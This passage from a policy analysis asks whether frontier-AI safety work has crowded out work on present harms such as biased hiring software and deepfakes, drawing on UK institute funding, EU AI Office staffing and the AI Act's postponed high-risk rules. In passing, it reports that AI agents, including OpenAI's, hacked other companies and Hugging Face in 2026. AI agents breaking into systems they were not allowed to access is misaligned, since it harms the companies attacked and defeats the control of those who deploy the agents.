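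The change removed discrimination from the institute's remit but added some work on present harms. The government set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images.

Politics may explain the change better than growing concern about catastrophe. The government announced it three days after US Vice-President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation at an AI summit in Paris and promised to keep American AI free of "ideological bias". British ministers wanted good relations with the new administration. If they dropped bias and free speech as topics to avoid a quarrel with Washington, they might have done so even without new work on weapons and cyberattacks. In that case, the frontier-risk agenda would not have displaced them.

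The institute continued to work on broader social effects. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots as well as cyber and biological risks. Its grants moved closer to the new remit. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes a £5 million fund that the institute opened in March 2025, offering up to £200,000 per project. The fund covers misuse, human oversight and failures of AI in finance, healthcare and energy. Such failures can harm people whether or not they are classed as frontier risks, but the announcement doesn't mention discrimination.

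The EHRC and the ICO can still act on biased systems once people use them, but they can't easily replace the institute's early access to models. A tester who finds before release that a model ranks women's CVs lower can ask the developer to fix it once, while a regulator may have to pursue every employer that builds the model into its hiring software. More money for the EHRC would not give it that access. The institute's technical staff could do the testing, but they are scarce, the EU AI Office and other employers compete for them, and testing for bias would leave them less time for other tests.

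### The missing AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised, in a single sentence, binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The promise on deepfakes, a present harm, moved faster. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, included a new offence of creating intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent. By December 2026 the government had still not introduced a frontier-model bill.

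In early 2025 the government still planned an AI bill. It intended to give the institute a basis in law and to keep supporting regulators as they wrote guidance for their own sectors, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By October 2025, evidence published by the UK Parliament described rumours that ministers had postponed even the consultation until the new year. The same evidence criticised the bill's expected scope, which the government had summarised as "tomorrow's models, not today's", as too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

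The deepfake offence is a weak example of the displacement that frontier-risk campaigners complain about, because it took up little of a much larger data bill that the government would have passed anyway. The long dispute between the Commons and the Lords over copyright in AI training data is a better candidate, since it delayed the data bill in 2025 and occupied the same ministers as the frontier bill. Even so, ministers reportedly held back the frontier bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, a reason unrelated to parliamentary time.

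Two parliamentary committees have since asked for legislation. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop dangerous ones, and that the institute has no statutory power. The committee wants heavier duties for systems that pose higher risks.

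The Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposal covers both agendas. Its report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. But its suggested prohibitions range from inappropriate profiling to developing very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). The details would depend on a public consultation. The ICO was less convinced that the law needed changing, and told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

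The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a bill centred on the most dangerous systems. The committee wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that can pause risky training and delay or prohibit a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It also wants clearer liability and routes to redress, which would help people whom AI has already harmed. A backbencher has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several attempts to restrict AI development, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Backbench bills seldom pass unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

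A combined bill would save legislative time, but a single regulator could increase competition for money and staff. The FCA and the ICO now have income that UK AISI can't use. If Parliament moved their AI work into a new body with one budget, its chief executive could move staff from investigating biased lending to testing models, or the reverse. Separate budgets for each kind of work would reduce that risk but make it harder to respond when one kind suddenly became urgent. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise a related concern, that a central body might lack the existing regulators' specialist knowledge of their industries.

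In the government's first response, a spokesperson said that AI was bringing both opportunities and risks and that the UK had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. This did little to answer a report largely about discrimination, privacy and redress, because the institute doesn't focus on bias and can't order a company to compensate anyone. In this small example, frontier-risk work served as political cover. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, accused ministers of lacking urgency and taking a wait-and-see approach, as TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported. The government's formal reply was due by 14 November, but three days later Ludlam and her co-authors still described it as expected.

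## How the EU AI Office divides its staff

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, already works on both agendas. A UK parliamentary committee has only proposed such an office. The EU office's managers divide one staff among frontier risk, present harms and promoting European AI, so direct competition for staff should be easier to see there than between separate agencies.

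The office's legal duties come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. It has another for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in sensitive areas the act lists, such as hiring or credit, or as safety components of regulated products.

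Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the EU market, enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, with the office's support. They can investigate biased hiring software without much help from the office, but they cannot take over the case if the office neglects a dangerous model. A manager at the office who is short of staff therefore has a reason to protect the work on models first.

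### Six units

The office opened in 2024 with five units and later added one for health. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists all six, along with a lead scientific adviser and an adviser on international affairs.

| Unit | Main work |
|---|---|
| AI Safety | Evaluates the most capable models and checks how developers manage severe risks |
| Regulation and Compliance | Works with member states to apply the AI Act uniformly and contributes to investigations |
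| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and development |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Oversees AI strategy and encourages companies to adopt AI |
| AI for Societal Good | Supports uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis |
| AI in Health and Life Science | Works on AI in medicine and biology |

Neither enforcement unit works on only one agenda. The AI Safety unit supervises how developers handle "systemic risks", which include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission also counts harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks. An evaluator looking for either of these could find a present harm. The unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, who together with Alan Chan had argued in 2023 that present and catastrophic harms share the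 same causes.

### Counting the staff

Published headcounts run from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different parts of the office.

| Date | Part of the office | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Whole office, planned | more than 140 |
| Autumn 2025 | Whole office | more than 125 |
| 2026, before August | Whole office | more than 140 |
| 2026, before August | AI Safety | more than 40 |
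| Late July 2026 | AI Safety | 36 or 37 |
| Late July 2026 | AI Safety plus Regulation and Compliance | 71 |
| September 2026 | AI Safety | about 40 |

Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* gives the original target. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160. The Commission's web page still said 125 after May 2026, probably because nobody had updated it.

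Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave the higher figures in a written reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the Safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

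Counts of the Safety unit's staff differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, gives 37 officials. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the New York Times put the number at about 40 in September. Some counts may include temporary staff that others leave out, or people may have left between counts.

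Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in the summer of 2026 that the two enforcement units had 71 people in total. Regulation and Compliance had 35 of them if AI Safety had 36, or 30 if AI Safety had 41. The two units are close in size, and AI Safety is probably a little larger.

If the office had 141 people, the smallest number that fits "more than 140", then 70 of them, about half, worked outside the two enforcement units. They were in the four units for research, innovation and useful applications, or among the advisers and management. If the total was 126, then 55 people, or 44%, worked outside the enforcement units.

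So AI Safety could gain posts without Regulation and Compliance losing any. The Commission could instead fund ten fewer posts in research and innovation. Someone who manages robotics grants can't immediately start evaluating models for cyberattack skills, but as people leave, the Commission can advertise AI safety jobs instead of their old ones.

Transformer puts the office's budget at €46.5 million, citing the Centre for Future Generations. That is less than half of what the UK's institute started with. Transformer doesn't break the figure down by unit or year, so the figure doesn't show which agenda gets the money.

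### Inside the Regulation and Compliance unit

It is unclear how the 30 to 35 people in Regulation and Compliance split their time. Their unit has to help national authorities apply the high-risk rules consistently. It also deals with practices that the AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring, and contributes to investigations of companies that make general-purpose models. Even those investigations aren't all frontier-risk work, because every such company has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

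If the whole unit worked on present harms, that agenda would have almost as many enforcement staff as AI Safety. If half its time went to general-purpose models, the equivalent of 15 to 18 people would remain for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and national authorities in 27 countries. Even this lower figure would not show that frontier-risk work had displaced work on present harms, because most high-risk duties don't apply yet and the unit may have needed fewer people for them in 2026 than it will later.

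Complaints from the public will also affect how the office divides its staff. In the summer of 2026 the office opened separate channels for complaints from citizens and businesses, for whistleblowers at AI companies, and for firms worried about the models their products depend on. Citizens are more likely to complain about a fake nude image or a chatbot posing as a person than about a model's ability to help build a weapon. If the office receives many complaints, lawyers who might have helped with a case against a frontier developer will have to read them.

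### Did the code of practice delay the high-risk guidelines?

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Begins* reports that consultation on a draft ran until 23 June.

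This looks like a plausible case of displacement, because the office finished a document for frontier developers and was late with one that matters mainly for present harms. The Safety unit's code and the guidelines also competed for the time of at least one person, Lucilla Sioli, who led the whole AI Office. According to tportal, she ran the Safety unit as well, because it had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

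The 2025 code is a less likely cause of the missed deadline because the office finished it almost seven months before the high-risk guidelines were due, and independent experts did much of the drafting. The Commission published guidelines on prohibited practices, a present-harm subject, in February 2025, when that drafting was well under way. Around the missed deadline, the office was also preparing a second code of practice, on labelling deepfakes and other AI-generated content. That code addresses present harms too, and it would have competed with the high-risk guidelines closer to their deadline than the 2025 code did.

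It is unclear why the guidelines themselves were late. The official explanation concerns wider problems with the high-risk rules. In November 2025 Virkkunen told Euronews (2025) that the Commission was "really facing challenges" with the stage of the AI Act due the following August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) later attributed the heavier burden on companies to delays in the technical standards and in the national arrangements for supervising and certifying high-risk systems.

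Standards bodies write the standards and national governments set up their own authorities, so neither reason involves the code or the AI Office's workload. Extra lawyers in Brussels could have sped up the guidelines but would not have removed either problem. By late 2025 the Commission was also proposing to postpone the high-risk duties, which made finishing the guidelines less urgent. An internal work plan showing that staff left the guidelines to work on the code would change this assessment.

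### New duties under the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed the high-risk duties, also gave the AI Office more to supervise. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes two additions. The office has exclusive responsibility for AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, as the EU's Digital Services Act defines them. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of these powers to 2 August 2026.

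The AI Office would supervise a tool for ranking job applicants if OpenAI sold it and ran it on its own model, but a Spanish authority would supervise a similar tool that a Spanish start-up built on OpenAI's model. However, national authorities supervise AI in regulated products, the courts, policing, border control and financial institutions, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A bank's credit-scoring system therefore stays with a national authority even if the bank also built the model it runs on.

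These new tasks belong largely to the present-harm agenda. The office may have to examine training data for bias, deal with complaints and fine companies. From 2 December 2026, it also has to apply the AI Act's ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A scandal over one popular chatbot could occupy lawyers and technical staff who would otherwise work on frontier models.

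The Commission saw advantages in having one office supervise both a model and the products its developer makes from it. In the financial statement attached to its proposal, which the Council of the EU has published, it said that evaluating them together would give a fuller picture of the risks. It also hoped the arrangement would relieve national authorities that struggled to find specialists. The AI Office might lose time for frontier work while national authorities gained time for other high-risk systems, a gain that a count of Brussels staff alone would miss.

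#### Did staff come with the duty?

The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time equivalents, 38 of them additional and 15 from the office's existing staff. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described all 53 as new hires, which overstates the increase by 15.

The Commission said it could redeploy only 15 people because its staff were "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act. The redeployed staff would include five officials and five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise. From 2028, another three contract agents would run a sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can develop and test AI systems.

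This is the clearest plan in the EU case to move staff from one kind of AI work to another. It doesn't fit the usual complaint, because the new work is mostly about products already in use. Any of the 15 who had been supervising frontier models would move from frontier-risk work to present-harm work, while any who had been supporting national authorities would stay on present-harm work. The plan doesn't identify their old jobs, but the emphasis on legal skills suggests that more would come from Regulation and Compliance than from AI Safety.

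"Fully allocated" also needs some caution. Roughly half the office works in units that mainly promote or fund AI, and it seems unlikely that all of those people are fully occupied with implementing the AI Act. The Commission may have meant only its enforcement staff. If so, staffing does limit enforcement in the short run, but the limit depends partly on how much of the office the Commission reserves for innovation.

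AP reported at the end of July 2026, amid alarm over AI agents that had hacked other companies, that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission had asked for the same number in November 2025, mainly to supervise AI systems and run the sandbox. The hacking incidents came well after that request, though they may have made recruitment more urgent.

The duty also took effect before most of the staff arrived. Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract positions in the two enforcement units and expected about 40 more posts to become available during 2027. These are probably the 38 posts in the financial statement, so adding the two figures would count the same posts twice. If the Commission fills all 40 and nobody leaves, the two units will grow by 56%, from 71 people to 111.

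The wait for recruits may do little harm at first, because the duties for high-risk AI systems used in hiring and similar areas have been postponed to December 2027. Until then, the office mainly has to apply the AI Act's prohibitions and transparency rules to the systems it has taken over. If the recruits arrive on time, they could be in place before most of the work begins.

The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the Digital Services Act, so another Commission team will handle some of its harms. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers the Act the main law covering ChatGPT's risks to fundamental rights, elections and children. She recommends that the team enforcing it and the AI Office link their risk assessments. If they do, the AI Office could use some of the other team's work instead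 of assigning its own staff to the same questions.

### The first information requests

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order corrections. The Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By 26 August, more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests for information under the new powers, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

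Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* instead puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone and dates the requests to 29 August. That date can't be right for all the requests, since Borak had reported them three days earlier. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, a Commission spokesman gave more than 30 as the total for both subjects, which fits Virkkunen's numbers.

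The safety questions covered protection against attacks and insider threats, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

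Measured by number of companies, about two-thirds of this first effort concerned copyright. These requests can count as work on present harms, since the pause letter's critics had included data theft among those harms. But the requests do little for a job applicant whom software has rejected because of her age.

The number of companies is a poor measure of staff time anyway. Suppose a reply about safety takes 15 working days to assess and one about copyright takes three. Ten safety replies would then take 150 days, more than twice the 60 days needed for 20 copyright replies. These durations are invented, but Virkkunen did say that advanced models had become harder to evaluate and that the work needed great expertise and enough time. She was still assessing the replies on 9 October, according to Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026).

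The requests show that the office can start work on both subjects at once. Handling both will be harder if the replies justify formal investigations into a frontier developer's security and several companies' use of copyrighted work. Both would need lawyers, who would most likely come from Regulation and Compliance.

### How many people the office needs

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 staff. Transformer reports the figure but gives no calculation for it. In autumn 2026 Voss said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted. He belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so he isn't simply attacking a political opponent.

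Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead. Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU policy at Pour Demain, told Politico that money alone would not be enough. He also wanted competitive pay, secure contracts and direct channels of communication, since low salaries and slow hiring have held the office back. Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts have also asked for 160 people in an open letter, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders.

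Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, agrees that the office is badly short of people. He compares it with the Commission's Digital Services Act team, which had a larger staff and years of experience enforcing competition law. He thinks the Omnibus duties to supervise ordinary AI products "compound the resourcing challenge" for the people who oversee advanced models. The critics of 2023 had the opposite worry about competition between the two agendas.

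These estimates exclude some outside help. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who mainly advise on general-purpose models and systemic risks. A separate Advisory Forum covers standards and other issues in applying the act, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles there. The panel gives the frontier-risk agenda specialist advice without using 60 of the office's posts, but its members can't replace full-time investigators.

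Voss's figure of 200 staff covers everything the two units do, while Pour Demain's 160 covers only general-purpose models. The Commission's planned 111 would fall short of both. If the two units reached 200 and assigned 160 to general-purpose models, 40 would remain for high-risk systems, prohibited practices and national authorities. That is only slightly more than Regulation and Compliance has now, and by then the unit would also have the high-risk duties and the Omnibus tasks.

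## National enforcement of the EU's high-risk rules

National authorities, not the EU AI Office, check most hiring software, and national budgets pay for this work. The AI Act's duties for such software were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models. The EU kept that date for the Commission's powers but postponed the hiring rules to December 2027, so frontier supervision appears to have gone ahead before protections for job applicants.

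### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose a start-up in Cork sells software that ranks job applicants, and a hotel chain and a city council both buy it. The AI Act lists recruitment as a sensitive area, so the tool is a high-risk system.

Once the duties begin, the start-up will have to do its own assessment of the tool before selling it. It must check its data for bias, write technical documentation, make sure a person can oversee the tool, and declare that the tool complies. No outside inspector has to approve the tool. The Future of Life Institute, whose June 2026 guide tracks national authorities, explains that the act requires third-party assessment only for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it.

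Testing for bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity. The act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data under strict safeguards. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended that permission to organisations that use the systems, so the hotel chain could run its own test.

The hotel chain and the council must also follow the start-up's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that they use it. As a public body, the council must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it. That duty begins on 2 December 2027, and the council will have to send the results to its market surveillance authority, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The hotel chain doesn't have to do this assessment for hiring software.

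In Ireland the authority would probably be the Workplace Relations Commission, which already hears complaints of discrimination at work. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, such bodies can examine a developer's documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them, so a rejected job applicant wouldn't have to prove discrimination first.

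Article 77 of the act gives separate rights to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and data-protection authorities. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission could ask for any documentation that companies create or keep under the act, if it needed the material for its work. If the documents were not enough to establish whether the tool discriminated, the commission could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Article 77 doesn't let the commission fine the start-up or take the tool off the market.

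A request under these rights may turn up almost nothing before December 2027, because developers don't have to produce most of the documentation on high-risk systems until then. In a country without a market surveillance authority, nobody can organise the test.

If OpenAI had built the tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, but the Irish authority would still supervise the hotel chain. The Irish authority could ask the AI Office to act against OpenAI, and the office would have four months to announce whether it will act. A staff shortage in Brussels could therefore slow an Irish discrimination case, but only if the tool's developer also made the underlying model.

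### Separate budgets

The AI Act requires each country to give its authorities adequate money, staff and equipment, but it sets no minimum. The AI Office draws on the EU budget, so any savings from cutting its model evaluators would not go to national authorities such as Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission.

National governments pay much of the EU budget, so they indirectly help fund the AI Office, but the sums are small. If the office costs €46.5 million, as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, a country that pays a fifth of the EU budget covers about €9.3 million of it. Closing the office probably wouldn't return that money to national governments, because the EU sets its spending limits for seven years at a time and the Commission would most likely spend the money on something else.

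Direct competition is more likely inside a single national agency. Italy is the best place to look for it, because it made its National Cybersecurity Agency the market surveillance authority. The agency's director may have to choose between assigning staff to defend against AI-assisted cyberattacks and assigning them to check hiring software for bias. A breakdown of the agency's staff by task, before and after Italy's AI law took effect in October 2025, would show which kind of work grew.

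Several other countries, including Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia, chose a communications regulator. In those countries, staff who inspect hiring software are more likely to lose time to broadband disputes than to work on the risk of losing control of AI.

### How many countries have an authority

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk products. The latest count, dated 9 November 2026, comes from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report based on Politico's work. In that count, 16 of the 27 countries had missed the deadline. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia still had no authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions.

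EU countries have been slow to appoint regulators. ECO's *Portugal is not alone* counted seven countries with a regulator in September 2025. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, noted that the European Commission's list had contact points for eight in March 2026. An undated version of the list also has eight, and marks those in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as provisional. In June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries with both kinds of authority.

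The counts also disagree about individual countries. The institute considered Hungary finished because a government decree had made a minister the market surveillance authority, but the November count lists Hungary among six countries without one. The institute also considered Denmark finished, under a law in force since August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. The Danish law may cover only part of the act. Either way, a country can appear on a list of designations before it has an office that will accept complaints.

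Governments were much quicker to name Article 77 bodies. The deadline was 2 November 2024, and Euronews reported six months later that only Italy and Hungary had missed it. By June 2026 all 27 countries had named at least one. Hungary and Latvia each have one, while Belgium, Germany and Spain each have 20. Most governments could list existing ombudsmen and equality bodies, which costs nothing.

None of these counts covers funding. The act requires governments to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' funding and staff. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the duties for AI used in hiring begin. They should show which designated authorities have inspectors.

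### Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany

Four countries that chose different designs show how hard it will be to compare their resources.

| Country | Likely supervisor of a hiring tool | Legal position in June 2026 | Article 77 bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | A specialised AI agency | Agency in place, rest of the law in draft | 20 |
| Ireland | Workplace Relations Commission, one of 15 authorities | Law in force | 9 |
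| Netherlands | Probably the data-protection authority, one of ten | Draft law | 6 |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Draft law before parliament | 20 |

Spain created its agency in 2023, before the AI Act became law and before the AI Office opened. Technology's Legal Edge reported that Germany's digital ministry was still consulting the federal states on a draft bill in autumn 2025, after the deadline. The German cabinet didn't adopt the bill until February 2026.

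Ireland gave enforcement to existing bodies. *Ready Set Regulate Ireland's New National AI Office and Competent Authorities* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a committee of all 15 authorities, which first met in September 2025, and plans for a National AI Office to coordinate them by August 2026.

The Irish design suits a case about hiring because the Workplace Relations Commission knows employment law, but the design requires more technical staff. With two AI specialists in every authority, Ireland would need 30 and the Netherlands 20. The AI Office's whole Regulation and Compliance unit has about 30 people. Ireland is unlikely to hire that many specialists, so its authorities will probably share them or give the work to staff who already have other duties. A single agency like Spain's can use the same few engineers for hiring, credit and education cases, though it has to learn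 each field.

It is unclear how many people any of the four has assigned to high-risk systems. An agency's total staff would be a poor guide, since the Federal Network Agency, for example, also regulates energy, telecoms and railways. A useful comparison would count only the posts and money each government added for the AI Act.

Data-protection authorities are the most likely to receive new duties without more funding. They are market surveillance authorities in Denmark and Malta, and draft laws would give them the role in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovakia. In Hungary, the data-protection authority is the only Article 77 body. The national laws and drafts assign the duties, but an authority gets more inspectors only if its budget grows. Otherwise, it will have to move staff from privacy cases to examine hiring software, and two parts of the present-harm agenda would compete for the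 same people.

### The postponement

The Omnibus changed some of the AI Act's dates and left others alone:

| Date | Rules that apply from then | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers over those developers | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Labels for deepfakes and notices for chatbot users | Same |
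| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None, new bans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in hiring, credit and other listed areas | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The EU delayed its high-risk rules by 16 months for hiring software and by 12 months for AI in products. It didn't change the date for the Commission's powers over models, so the postponement gave frontier supervision no extra time. The only extra money for frontier supervision is through the staff planned for the AI Office's new duties, most of which concern ordinary AI products.

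The delay will affect applicants beyond the 16 months because the act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Cork start-up could sell its tool in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged, and avoid most of the duties for private customers.

#### Late standards

The official reasons were late technical standards and late national arrangements. Standards matter because a developer that follows the right one is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, the start-up would have to work out for itself how much testing for bias is enough.

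Developers of general-purpose models didn't have to wait for standards bodies, because they already had the 2025 code of practice. This difference explains much of the timing of the rules without assuming a trade-off between the two agendas.

Late standards explain only part of the delay, though. The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to the readiness of standards, as Christoph describes, with December 2027 as the latest date for systems like hiring tools. The final law fixed the dates instead. If the standards are ready in spring 2027, job applicants will still have to wait until December for the rules to apply. Fixed dates help companies plan, but they also give extra time to companies that no longer need it.

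The act also lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when standards are late. Writing them would have taken engineers and lawyers, some from the AI Office. If officials rejected this option because those people were busy with frontier models, the frontier-risk agenda contributed to the delay, but that reason does not appear in the Omnibus.

#### Late governments

Governments missed the 2025 deadline, which became one of the reasons for postponing the rules through the Omnibus. At least one government now cites the Omnibus as a reason for being late. Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, told the public broadcaster that Estonia's delay was partly due to the EU changing its AI legislation (ERR News, *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). She expects decisions early in the next parliament's term.

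Ordinary administrative delay seems a better explanation for the missing authorities than a preference for frontier supervision, which the Commission does anyway. Governments are also slow with AI projects they support. The managers of a €30 billion programme for large AI data centres, which belongs to neither agenda, have postponed its deadline twice, most recently to give countries time to finish their budget procedures.

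#### Pressure to simplify

Businesses and governments had also been demanding lighter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) recalls the talk of "simplification", "burden reduction" and competitiveness around the Omnibus. She thinks that the AI Act overregulates, and that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time.

The rest of the Omnibus fits this explanation. It simplified registration for some AI systems and let more small companies use a lighter quality-management procedure. It also weakened a duty to make sure staff understand AI. That duty had applied since February 2025, so the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is not quite right to say that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

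If the EU delayed the high-risk duties to help business, that could also explain why it kept the date for the rules on general-purpose models. Those rules apply to a few dozen developers, while the high-risk duties apply to many ordinary companies that make or use AI. Delaying the rules for model developers would have done little for a small European manufacturer.

Fear of rogue AI agents came too late to explain the postponement. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the final law is dated 8 July 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Even if the AI Act had contained no rules on frontier models, the standards would have been late, the governments would have been slow and the companies would have been unhappy. The frontier-risk agenda therefore probably did not displace the hiring rules.

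### Present-harm rules that went ahead

The Omnibus also sped up protection from one present harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Legislators then added two prohibitions to the Omnibus, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Both took effect less than five months after the law's date.

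Companies that break the bans can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the limit for developers of general-purpose models. On the first day of the bans, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

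The same law brought forward a ban on fake nudes and delayed the duties on hiring software, though both address present harms. A scandal added to the pressure for the ban, which needs no technical standard to take effect. The hiring duties are long and technical, and the people they protect often don't know that software rejected them.

National enforcement is also a weak point for the new bans. A woman in Austria can go to court, or complain to the AI Office if the system falls within its remit. To complain about other systems, she needs a national authority, which Austria hasn't named.

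Applicants have some protection while the high-risk duties are postponed. EU and national discrimination law covers employers that use hiring software, and data-protection law limits fully automated decisions. But an applicant who sues has to find evidence of what the tool did, and those duties would have required its developer to document much of that.

### What rights groups object to

Civil-rights groups mostly blame weak enforcement on governments and the Commission rather than on frontier regulation. In September 2025, two months before the Omnibus proposal, 31 organisations protested that almost no country had met its duties on time. EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025) accuses the Commission of encouraging governments as they missed their deadlines. The signatories wanted working authorities, which shrinking the frontier-model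 team in Brussels would not have provided.

Another complaint was about access to officials. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and others signed Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, which objected to the slow creation of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which gives civil society and companies a formal role. The forum has since begun work, and in November its members elected a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, so rights groups now have a regular way to argue for the postponed duties.

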